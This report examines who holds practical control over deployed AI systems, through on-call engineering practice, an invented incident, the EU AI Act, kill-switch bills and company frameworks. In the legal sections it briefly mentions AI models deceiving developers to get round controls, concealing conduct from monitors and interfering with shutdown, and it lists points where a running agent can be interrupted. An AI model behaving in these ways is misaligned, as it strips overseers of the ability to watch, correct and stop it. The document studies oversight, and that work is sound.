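# Who Holds Practical Control over Deployed AI Systems Day to Day

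## What practical control means and how it can be studied

Practical control over an AI system in use is the ability to notice what the system is doing, to change or halt it, and to keep the change in place. Laws and company policies name people who are supposed to oversee such systems, such as an executive or a safety committee, but often other people are the ones who can change the system on a given night. If a chatbot starts giving harmful answers at two in the morning, the vice-president responsible for it is asleep and may never have used the tools that change it, while the engineer on call has them open. According to *Being On-Call*, a chapter of Google's handbook for site reliability engineers, who keep large online services working, that engineer typically has five minutes to start work on a problem in a system that users depend on directly.

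Practical control sometimes rests with whoever can physically stop a change in time. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues describe a near miss at Google in which an engineer submitted a change that would have caused a major outage, then unplugged the desktop computer before the change could spread. A manager with the authority to forbid the change could have done so only after hearing about it.

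### The parts of a running system

What users experience as one AI system is a set of parts that different people can change at different times.

| Part | What it is | Who usually changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model turns input into output | Research and training teams, who replace one version with another |
| Serving computers | The chips and software that run the model and return its answers | SREs and other infrastructure engineers |
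| System prompt | Standing instructions that the company gives the model before the user's message | Product engineers, sometimes with policy staff |
| Harness | The software around the model that sets its defaults, memory, tools and instructions | Product engineers |
| Filters | Separate checks that block or flag requests and answers | Trust-and-safety staff |
| User access | Accounts, usage limits, and the countries or customers that the company admits | Account, security and legal staff |

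The division of labour varies, and in a small firm one person may do most of the work. A firm that rents a model over the internet can change only its own prompt, harness, filters and user accounts. It depends on the supplier for the weights and the serving computers.

Users seldom know which part has changed. In March and April 2026, people who used Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, complained that the model had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. On 26 March it shipped a cost-saving change for idle sessions, with a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of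 answers. Staff undid the three changes on 7, 10 and 20 April. The changes did not affect the interface through which other firms' software reaches the model. Users could raise the reasoning setting themselves, but most kept the lower default even after on-screen notices, so the company's choice of default in effect set the level for most users.

A similar run of complaints in 2025 came from problems with the computers that served the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three separate faults in a service that runs on three hardware platforms.

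Finding which part is at fault also largely settles who has to repair it. Todd Underwood, who leads reliability at Anthropic, offers a rule of thumb in Google Prodcast's *The One With AI and Todd Underwood*. If a new model is terrible, the person who launched it takes it back. If a model that nobody has touched for weeks turns bad, and five others turn bad with it, the cause is probably in the shared systems and the problem is his. Underwood also points out that faulty live safety checks on users' requests can disable every session, even when nothing is wrong with the model.

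### An invented incident

The following incident is invented, to show how the ordinary vocabulary of operations fits together.

A travel company runs a booking assistant on a rented model. One afternoon a product engineer adds a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers. The new prompt goes first to 5 per cent of conversations while the rest continue under the old one. This is a staged release. Engineers also call it canarying, which Google's *Canarying Releases* defines as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation. The arithmetic is simple: if a faulty version spoils 20 per cent of the requests it handles, and it handles 5 per cent of all requests, then 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, and 1 per cent of all requests suffer. An immediate release to everyone would have spoiled 20 per cent. (The sum assumes that load is even.)

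The travel company's automatic comparison covers failed requests and response times. Both look fine, and responses are faster because the new prompt produces shorter answers. At six o'clock, the new prompt goes live for all users.

The assistant has stopped mentioning cancellation deadlines, and at 9.40 that evening a supervisor in customer support sees a cluster of complaints. The supervisor cannot change the assistant but can page the engineer on call, whose turn it is to respond to alerts. According to Google's *On-Call*, such engineers diagnose an incident, mitigate it, fix it or escalate it. The engineer cannot yet tell whether the problem comes from the prompt or from a new model version that the supplier released that morning. She could switch the assistant off and send customers to the fallback, a telephone queue, but only four people staff it at night. Instead she performs a rollback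 and restores the afternoon's prompt, which is the milder step if she is wrong. Walcer and colleagues recommend the same caution, after a risky attempt to shed load during a YouTube outage in 2016 set off further failures.

By 10.15 the complaints have stopped. The rollback was a mitigation: it reduced the harm before anybody had explained the cause.

At seven the next morning, the company's release software does its daily install of the latest approved settings and brings back the short-answer prompt, because the engineer had corrected the live system but not the stored copy. The product manager, who has the final say over the prompt, likes the shorter answers because they cost less, and agrees to change it only after an hour's argument. Later that week the engineer writes a postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines this as a written record of an incident, its impact, the actions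 people took, the causes, and the follow-up work that should prevent a repeat.

### Four abilities

Nobody in the story had practical control alone. The support supervisor noticed the fault but could not act on it directly. The engineer could act, and the rota allowed her to, but her repair lasted only nine hours. The manager could have made the repair last from the start but was at home. Practical control therefore consists of four abilities: noticing a problem, being technically able to act, being allowed to act, and making the action last. One person may have all four, or they may be split among several people.

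Faults can be hard to notice because a system can be running and responding quickly while its outputs are wrong. Anthropic began investigating the Claude Code complaints in early March 2026 but at first could not easily distinguish them from the usual variation in user feedback. Neither its tests nor its staff's own use of the product initially reproduced the faults. Alarms on single components can also miss large outages in which no single component fails, the subject of a chapter in *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026).

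Technical ability means having the access, the tools and a working route to the machine, and it is separate from permission. Google Cloud describes an AI agent that helps engineers repair live systems by choosing commands from a fixed set. A policy layer may block even a valid command, for example because the rules forbid global restarts at peak traffic or require two people to approve. In that case, the agent has the technical ability to act but lacks permission. An executive who has permission to order a shutdown may still be unable to make it happen, because they have no login and do not know whom to contact.

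An action may not last after the person who took it goes home. Software can reinstate the old setting, as at the travel company. A colleague or superior can reverse the decision, and users can move to a copy of the system that is still running. A rollback made at night may be undone by morning, so an account that ends when the alarm stops doesn't show whether the person could make the change last.

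### Formal and real authority

Economists distinguished the right to make decisions from effective control over them long before today's language-model chatbots. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the first formal authority and the second real authority. They attribute the gap between the two to information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants.

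In their model a subordinate looks for a project and recommends it to his superior. Some projects are harmful, so a person who knows nothing about them does better to choose none. With probability *E* the superior finds out what every project is worth and picks her favourite, which brings her *B*. Otherwise she learns nothing and relies on the subordinate, who finds out with probability *e* and recommends his own favourite. She approves it, because on average it still brings her *αB*, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his choice suits her. Her expected payoff is

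*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her own inquiries. The subordinate thus has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. To take figures for illustration, let the superior inform herself in 10 per cent of cases and the subordinate in 80 per cent. She then decides 10 per cent of the time and he decides 72 per cent. In the remaining 18 per cent neither knows enough and nothing happens. She holds formal authority in every case.

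In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority shifts to subordinates when a superior has too many matters to study each one, or when a matter is too urgent for her to investigate. Both conditions are normal during a night-time incident. Supervising subordinates more closely to counter this gives them less reason to find things out, because they expect to be overruled. If a manager reviews every decision the on-call engineer makes, the engineer may investigate less.

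The concept of real authority fits running machines imperfectly. Aghion and Tirole assume that the superior can reverse a choice before it does damage, but a faulty prompt can do its damage while the manager is asleep. Acting also takes more than information. The support supervisor knew more than anyone at 9.40 but couldn't act without access. Real authority explains a good deal about who decides, but much less about who has access to the controls or whether a fix will remain in place after the next release.

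### Kinds of evidence

Organisation charts and policies record formal authority. To learn who holds practical control, somebody has to find out what people did.

Ethnography is the most direct way to study practical control. A researcher spends weeks or months among people at work, watches and listens, often takes part, and writes down what happens, including things the workers would not think worth mentioning. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) draws on twelve weeks its first author spent as a member of a team building a language-model system, joining its meetings and informal discussions. A researcher in that position can hear the reasons for a decision while people are still arguing about it. But the method covers little ground, and twelve weeks with one team may not include a serious incident. The researcher's presence may also change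 how people behave, and the company has to agree to the study.

Interviews reach more people than observation and can cover events long past, but they capture only what people remember and are willing to tell. An engineer may say in good faith that she can roll back a change herself, when an observer would have seen her message two colleagues first. Some researchers combine recollections with records. In *Configuration Work* (2025), the researchers had workers bring both conversation logs and recollections to a shared studio for joint analysis, because generative AI services are closed to outsiders and keep changing during a study. The protocol typically lasts six to eight months.

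Incident reconstruction starts from logs, status pages, official findings and testimony, and its strength is establishing the order of events. According to InfoQ, users of Claude began reporting poor answers in August 2025. Anthropic's public log, *Model output quality* (2025), records mitigations in place by 12 September and the incident closed on 17 September, so weeks passed between the first complaints and the end of the trouble. Such logs seldom record who chose the mitigation or whether anybody objected.

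Company postmortems have more technical detail, but they have two weaknesses as evidence about control. Google tells its engineers to write about events rather than people, which makes it easier to admit mistakes but leaves out who made the decisions. Anthropic's account of the Claude Code faults dates every change but uses "we" throughout, so readers cannot tell which team wanted the lower default or who approved its reversal. Companies also choose which incidents to write up. In *Anthropic*, a blog post on the 2025 faults, the software developer Simon Willison quotes the company as saying "we don't typically share this level of technical detail about our infrastructure".

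Independent fieldwork could correct for this, but there is very little of it at the companies that build the most capable models. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies that had appeared by August 2025. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher observes and questions people as they work, and only nine included participants from Asia. Most of the research concerned older, predictive kinds of machine learning. Deng and colleagues call generative AI substantially under-studied, recommend future work at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and describe access to practitioners as a significant constraint. Their review covers responsible-AI work such as fairness testing and documentation and excludes studies of general software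 engineering. It is therefore only indirect evidence of how little outsiders know about night-time operations at these companies, though there is no obvious reason to expect access to be easier there.

Researchers have partly filled the gap with interviews. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with research scientists, including seven at frontier AI companies and four who had left such companies. The questions included how organisations decide on deployment, but the interviews provide only scientists' views, and the researchers did not observe any deployment decisions being made. Much of the other evidence comes from the companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (November 2026) relies heavily on publications by OpenAI and Anthropic, along with press reports and a risk report from the evaluation group METR. Company accounts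 are most trustworthy when they admit a fault or give a date that users can check against their own experience. They are much less reliable on internal disagreements and on incidents the company never wrote up.

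## Where laws and company policies place control

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one of the most detailed written descriptions of the person who oversees an AI system. It divides duties between the provider, which supplies a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 lists what a human overseer must be able to do, and Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint one.

### The overseer in the EU AI Act

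Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's answer without checking it. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The provider can build these measures in or specify them for the deployer to put in place. For remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by bodily features such as the face, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law may lift that rule for police and border work.

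Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. They must also monitor the system following the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the national market surveillance authority, which polices product safety.

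The provider of a system for ranking job applicants has to include displays and controls that let a person see when the rankings go wrong and halt them. An employer that buys the system has to choose that person and give her authority. If she suspects that the system marks down older applicants, she can stop it at her own firm, but the provider's other customers will go on using it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a survey of the law on halting AI systems, points out that a deployer's knowledge gives it no say in whether the system keeps running elsewhere.

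Articles 14 and 26 cover noticing a problem, the technical means of acting on it, and permission to act. They do much less to keep a stopped system off. Perez found no rule in the Act or any other instrument on who may authorise a restart or on what evidence. The Act also leaves "safe state" undefined. For the employer, it might mean that recruiters read applications themselves again, which works only if the firm still has enough recruiters.

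There is a further gap between the two articles. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that providers must design and specify oversight measures but that deployers have no clear duty to implement them. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, but on the paper's reading, that general duty does not clearly extend to complex oversight arrangements. Article 26(3) offers some support for a stricter reading. It preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which suggests that the drafters expected deployers to implement them. But it mentions implementation only in passing, in a clause about the deployer's freedom, so it is a weak basis for enforcement.

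### Which systems the duties cover, and from when

Both articles apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for use in one of the eight areas in Annex III, which include education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and the administration of justice.

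A general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk under the EU AI Act merely because millions of people use it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* contrasts a conversational tool that answers employees' general questions with one that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The same model could power both. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly conclude that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The boundary is often unclear. They cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 uses of AI, although it dates from March 2023, before lawmakers settled the final text.

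Separate rules apply to the general-purpose models on which AI systems are built. Under Article 93, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, commits companies to withhold or withdraw a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable, but the companies themselves decide whether they are. Gardhouse and colleagues found no specific guidance in the code on emergency stops for agents. For an ordinary chatbot, the Commission can therefore order the model off the market, but EU law does not require anyone to appoint an overseer with a stop button.

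Even for high-risk systems, the duties do not apply yet. Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, but nine days before that date the EU published an amending law that postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. In the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment procedures. The regulation also softens a duty that bears on overseers' competence. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

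### Full shutdown, emergency shutdown and the kill switch

California came close to a more direct rule with SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed that September. According to Perez, the bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown". The shutdown would have covered the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would use a shutdown, and to weigh the risk that a sudden one could disrupt critical infrastructure. In some circumstances, operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability.

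The state laws passed since then are mostly about information. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. If death or serious injury is imminent, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. Perez notes that neither law requires the recipient of a report to act on it or gives the recipient power to interrupt the model.

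Twelve states have also passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or intimacy. Operators must disclose that the user is talking to a machine and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but no state requires them to end the conversation. A failed California bill, the PAUSE Act, would have required the chatbot to stop replying after a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. The bill was unusually specific about who would do this work. It defined the moderator as an employee or agent of the operator, so the decision would have stayed with the company, which would have needed moderators on duty at all hours.

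Korea has an older rule that applies to systems in operation. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to life or body. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. However, the science minister may only recommend that companies adopt the shutdown measures. A company could therefore be required to use a mechanism that it had no duty to build. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, allows the minister to order an end to a violation, but only after an investigation.

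The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran on 23 July 2026, would pair the power to order an AI system stopped with a duty on the company to be able to stop it. It would apply to commercial systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

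The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". That term includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. It also includes any "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines so broadly that, read literally, it might cover fairly ordinary misbehaviour by an AI agent. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would verify this by audit or inspection. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day, and an appeal would not suspend the order.

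The bill also directs the Secretary to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system down or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. That would bring the law closer to what engineers commonly do, which is to roll a system back rather than stop it completely. But the bill has no terms for restarting a system and assigns no role to any particular person inside the company.

| Provision | Status in December 2026 | Who decides on a stop | Who has to carry it out |
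|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law, but not applicable before December 2027 | The deployer and its assigned overseer | The deployer, for its own use of the system |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | The developer, on conditions stated in advance | The developer, and in some cases the operator of a computing cluster |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | California's in force; New York's from January 2027 | No provision | No provision |
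| Korea, Article 60 | In force | The head of any central government agency | The developer, provider or user who receives the request |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill before Congress | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The company |

### Seven binding provisions in forty instruments

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and corporate frameworks and found binding stop requirements in seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, Korea's two framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU act, Korea's older act and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system in operation. Most of the others let officials suspend a service or require a company to do so. California's act only requires a provider to revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content, so other customers' copies keep running.

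None of the seven fully settles how several parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may restart. A few address some of these points. One of the Chinese measures requires providers that stop a service over a major security threat to keep the relevant records. In Vietnam, developers and providers must suspend, recall or repair a system after a serious incident, and state agencies can require suspension without waiting to see whether the company acts.

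The forty include thirteen very similar state laws on companion chatbots, and counting those as one entry would change the proportion to seven in 28. Perez also excludes laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes. A Texas statute, for example, requires officials to suspend, restrict or revoke a driverless vehicle's authorisation if it is not in safe operational condition. The survey therefore understates official powers over robotaxis and perhaps over other regulated machines. Its finding about coordination and restart would hold under either count because it rests on what the seven provisions contain. Governments can also stop AI systems under laws written for other purposes, as the United States did with an export-control directive to Anthropic in June 2026.

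### Who decides under the companies' frameworks

In the frameworks AI companies publish for handling severe risks, senior people make the decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave deployment decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework assigned approval of its response plans to corporate governance bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council.

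These roles concern whether to develop or release a model. Perez examined the three frameworks in use in October 2026 and found no provision in any of them for halting a model already running. Anthropic's July 2026 version commits the company to delaying development and deployment in two of three scenarios about competitors. Under Google DeepMind's, the company withholds deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI commits to halting further development if a model reaches its "Critical" threshold before adequate safeguards are specified. The frameworks also don't specify who would halt a live model, and they give the engineer on call no role.

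Even a pause in development can be limited. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Perez, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but development continued.

Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard is closer to daily operations. It requires developers to describe a rollback plan and a way to turn features off, including how long each takes to reach every place where the system runs. An engineer could use this description when a system fails at night. But Perez notes that the standard assumes these capabilities exist and does not require developers to build them.

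Outsiders cannot tell from the public frameworks whether an engineer who sees a dangerous fault may take a model offline at once or must first contact an executive. A company may still be prepared even if its framework doesn't cover this. Large internet companies keep on-call rotas and internal instructions that they do not publish, and Anthropic's staff did undo the faulty Claude Code changes.

### What the rules take for granted

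Most of these rules are designed for a situation in which a known person watches the system, sees that something is wrong, has time to decide and uses a switch that works. The applicant-ranking system fits this description fairly well, but many other systems do not.

It may be hard to identify who oversees a system that several firms share. Under the AI Act, a company that puts its own name on another firm's high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, can become the legal provider. The firm that trained the model and still runs it must then cooperate and give reasonable technical access, but the Act ties that help to compliance checks, without mentioning emergency stops. Perez observes that the duty to act can pass to a party less able to stop the system.

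The problem is also not always visible. The employer can compare rankings with applications, but it cannot inspect the model that produced the rankings. Its duty to monitor depends on instructions the provider wrote. Gardhouse and colleagues consider it naive to expect overseers to follow an AI agent's behaviour in real time, since agents can work faster than people and pass tasks to one another.

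The legal deadlines are also much longer than the five minutes that Google's on-call engineers typically have to respond. The AI Act gives providers up to fifteen days to report a serious incident to the authorities, ten if somebody has died and two for the most widespread cases. The AI Kill Switch Act would also allow a company fifteen days to report, and the Secretary could issue an order only after an incident had occurred. These deadlines apply only to reporting, and in both cases the company could stop a system sooner on its own. But officials who depend on these reports will usually become involved after the first decisions have been made.

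The idea of a single switch fits AI agents worst. Perez lists six places where somebody could interrupt an agent: the model, the connections to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. Suppose a company's purchasing agent starts ordering the wrong goods. If the model's supplier cuts it off, orders already in the queue may still go out. If the company shuts down the agent's program, someone can restart it on another server. Neither step cancels an order that a seller has already accepted. Gardhouse and colleagues add that an automatic kill switch needs triggers that designers can specify in advance, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state.

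### Can a duty create the overseer it requires?

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people are often unable to do the oversight that such policies assign to them. They may defer to a faulty recommendation or override a sound one. Green also argued that an oversight requirement can do harm, because it gives officials false confidence in a flawed algorithm and lets agencies and vendors blame the employee who approved the result. Green therefore wanted agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

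The best reply is that a legal duty can create the conditions it seems to depend on. A manager who must appoint an overseer with training and authority has a reason to hire one, pay for the training and put the authority in writing. If her boss refuses to let her stop the system because of a sales target, the overseer can cite Article 26 instead of relying only on her own opinion.

Older technologies give this reply some support. In 1893 Congress required interstate railways to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer driving a train could control its speed, rather than assuming that engineers already had that control. Perez also describes how airlines and railway companies kept engineering departments that could challenge manufacturers, supported by mandatory reporting and independent investigators. In those industries, the duty to oversee was only one of the institutions that accompanied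 the staffing.

An accident near Boston in February 2026 shows why it matters to make someone responsible for stopping a machine. Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a station escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. The danger was visible, and anyone could have pressed the marked, working stop button beside him, but no rider was responsible for doing so. Perez recounts that riders passed for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later.

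In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) agree with Green that overseers can miss errors, intervene badly and introduce their own biases. They also warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. But they treat these problems as design failures that organisations can often correct. They define oversight as deliberate, which means an organisation must assign it, train people for it and allow time for it. They would judge its success by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe, which is a harder test than whether someone has been formally named as an overseer.

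Gaube and colleagues also divide the work among different people. In their example of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist corrects individual reports as they come in, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and clinical safety officers watch for a decline in the software's accuracy. Green's criticism applies most strongly to the first radiologist, who must judge one output at a time under pressure. It applies less to staff who examine hundreds of results together and can have the system changed. Articles 14 and 26 do not distinguish between these jobs, so a deployer could appoint someone to check single outputs and still have nobody who would notice a slow decline in accuracy.

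The framework grew out of a seminar of specialists in 2025 and is a proposal, so it is not evidence that organisations which follow it prevent more harm. But it helps identify what the reply to Green needs, which is a duty that secures a person along with time, information and a usable means of intervention. Article 26 mentions competence, training, authority and support, but leaves the deployer to decide how much time and how many people these require. The deployer may also depend on the provider for information about the model and for any repairs to it. It is not yet known whether employers will respond by hiring overseers and giving them power, or by adding a line to an existing job description, because the duty binds none of them before December 2027.

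## How engineers keep large internet services running

Written accounts of control differed from the work itself long before AI. According to Orr and Crowfoot's *Design by Anecdote* (1992), Xerox's official position was that a photocopier technician needed to know only how to read and how to use hand tools, because the service manuals would direct everything else. Julian Orr, an anthropologist at the company's research centre in Palo Alto, took the technicians' training course and then went with them on service calls to see how they worked. His ethnography based on this fieldwork, *Talking about Machines*, was first published in 1996.

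The manuals consisted largely of decision trees of tests to run and parts to replace. Xerox's engineers wrote them without involving the technicians, and the manuals could not cover the many faults that appeared later. Xerox had designed the model that Orr mainly studied for fewer than 40,000 copies a month, but some customers made six or seven times as many.

Technicians learned about the new faults from one another, often over meals, in what Orr calls war stories. Stewart Brand's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* describes one of them. Xerox had issued an improved circuit board that no longer burned out when a certain component short-circuited. Instead, the machine crashed and showed an error code. The manual's page for that code listed several parts to replace, but not the faulty one. If a technician let the machine crash often enough, it sometimes showed a second code that pointed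 to the right component. The man telling the story and a colleague had spent four hours finding this out. Anyone who had heard the story would know to keep running the machine until the second code appeared.

The technicians also needed their customers. Geiger's review *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr* (2008) stresses Orr's view that the technicians maintained a relationship between themselves, the customers and the machines. Customers caused about half the faults and were often the only people who saw them happen, so technicians taught customers to describe what they had seen. One technician looked in the wastepaper bin first, because the spoiled copies could show a different fault from the one the customer had reported.

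Orr and Crowfoot call the technicians' control "fragile". Technicians only sometimes had accurate information about a machine, and they arrived after something had gone wrong, so they could restore a working state but not guarantee one. Their skill was also hard for the company to see. Brand describes a technician who kept notes out of his manual to satisfy the quality inspectors and did the job from a private sheet of tips. An inspector who checked the manual would have concluded that the written procedure determined how he worked.

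### How one test server affected several hundred others

Engineers who run internet services also depend on knowledge that is not in the manual, and their systems change far more often than photocopiers did. In March 2017, about 20 people from the SNAFUcatchers consortium met in New York to compare how they cope with this. The consortium consisted of IBM, the online marketplace Etsy, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University. The workshop's report is named after Stella, a snowstorm that stranded some of the participants.

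Each company's team presented an incident it had chosen and took questions from the other teams. The university's researchers, who had already spent weeks on site with the companies, looked for common patterns. They used process tracing, a method that draws on logs, chat records and interviews to reconstruct what people knew and did at each stage. The report does not identify which company had which incident.

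One incident began when staff tried to set up a single server for testing. The set-up failed because the stored version of Apache, the program that answers web requests, did not work with a new application. Staff changed the set-up instructions to install the newest version, but by default the change applied to all of the company's servers. An automatic process that checked for new instructions every ten minutes began installing the new Apache on several hundred live servers, where it failed to start.

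The installations were staggered, so the site slowed down gradually. The engineers noticed quickly, but they kept losing servers while they diagnosed the problem, and they had to judge how many they could do without. Some of their monitoring tools also depended on Apache and failed along with the site. Restarting Apache by hand worked, but clearing up all the effects took several hours.

The site survived because the update process was broken on a few servers, so they never received the new instructions and kept running the old version. Anyone inspecting the servers the day before would presumably have marked those few for repair.

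Whoever changed the instructions had the access and permission to do so, but wrongly believed that setting up one server could not affect the others. The travel company in the earlier example had a different problem, because the people who noticed the fault lacked either access or permission.

### The line of representation

The SNAFUcatchers report explains such surprises with the "line of representation", an idea associated with the physician and safety researcher Richard Cook. People are above the line, and the programs and computers that make up the service are below it, along with the tools for testing, releasing and monitoring the service. The line consists of screens, keyboards and commands, and people can learn about the system or act on it only through these.

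When an engineer types a command to stop a program, her only direct evidence that it has stopped is a message produced by another program. She infers the rest from her mental model, which is her picture of what is running and how the parts are connected. If a colleague added a second copy of the program last week without her knowledge, her model is out of date and the second copy is still running.

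The report quotes a rule that as a system becomes more complex, the accuracy of any one person's model of it falls rapidly. No engineer can avoid this by studying harder. The rule is called a theorem and is named after David Woods, who supervised the report, but it is a generalisation from experience. In all three incidents discussed at the workshop, experts discovered connections they had not known about. One participant said that the group's skill lay less in having a good model than in updating it efficiently.

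The same limit applies to the overseer in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. A stop button on a screen sends a request to software, and software also sends the message confirming the stop. The overseer has to infer whether the right thing has stopped, and she will usually know the system less well than the engineers do.

The commands engineers use may also stop working. The workshop's report uses the term "strange loop" for a part of a system that depends on the function it provides, as the monitoring tools in the Apache incident did. In another incident, a company had installed a program that recorded every command its engineers typed, partly so that their actions could be audited. When the logging system downstream became blocked, each command had to wait until the attempt to record it timed out. Even listing the files in a folder took minutes, and every command the engineers used to investigate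 slowed the machine further.

In the remaining incident, the broken service was the one the team normally used to change its settings. The engineers could repair it because they had agreed beforehand on another way to change them. Another example in the report is a company that released changes through an automated process, as often as twenty times a day. When maintenance work created a fault that could have disabled that process, the company treated the fault as a worse emergency than a site outage, because without the process nobody could have repaired the site quickly.

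### Deciding what to do during an outage

Engineers often mitigate an incident before they know its cause. According to Surfing Complexity's *dear researchers* (2026), they undo whatever changed around the time the trouble began, on much weaker evidence than a programmer looking for a permanent fix would accept.

John Allspaw studied how engineers make these choices in his master's thesis, *Trade-Offs Under Pressure* (Allspaw, 2015). The thesis is a case study of an outage at Etsy on 4 December 2014, during the Christmas shopping season. Five infrastructure engineers and three product engineers responded to the outage. Allspaw combined chat transcripts, records of the graphs that engineers opened, the times of code changes, and interviews that used prompts to help the engineers go back over the event.

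*Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), a summary of the thesis, gives the timeline. At 1.06 pm the personalised home page began to fail, and shoppers saw a generic list of popular items instead. At 1.18 an engineer noticed that the request that filled the page's sidebar had become very slow, and a minute later the group was discussing whether to turn the sidebar off. By 1.32 they had traced the errors to one closed shop. Four minutes later they found the link to it in an Etsy blog post by the shop's owner, an Etsy employee. The sidebar showed material from the blog, and because the error for a missing shop bypassed the cache of stored responses, every visit to the home page triggered a full new request.

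At about 1.40 the group brought in someone from the blog's team and decided to take the post down. By 2.15 the sidebar was back, but without its blog section, which the engineers left off overnight while they changed the code.

Allspaw identified four rules of thumb that the engineers used. They looked first for a recent change to the software that might explain the fault. When they found none, they widened the search to anything they could think of. They chose between leads by whichever past incident came to mind most easily, either a recent one or an old one that had been hard to diagnose. When they changed code to repair the site, they relied on colleagues' review more than on automated tests. Twice they released a change without waiting for the tests to finish.

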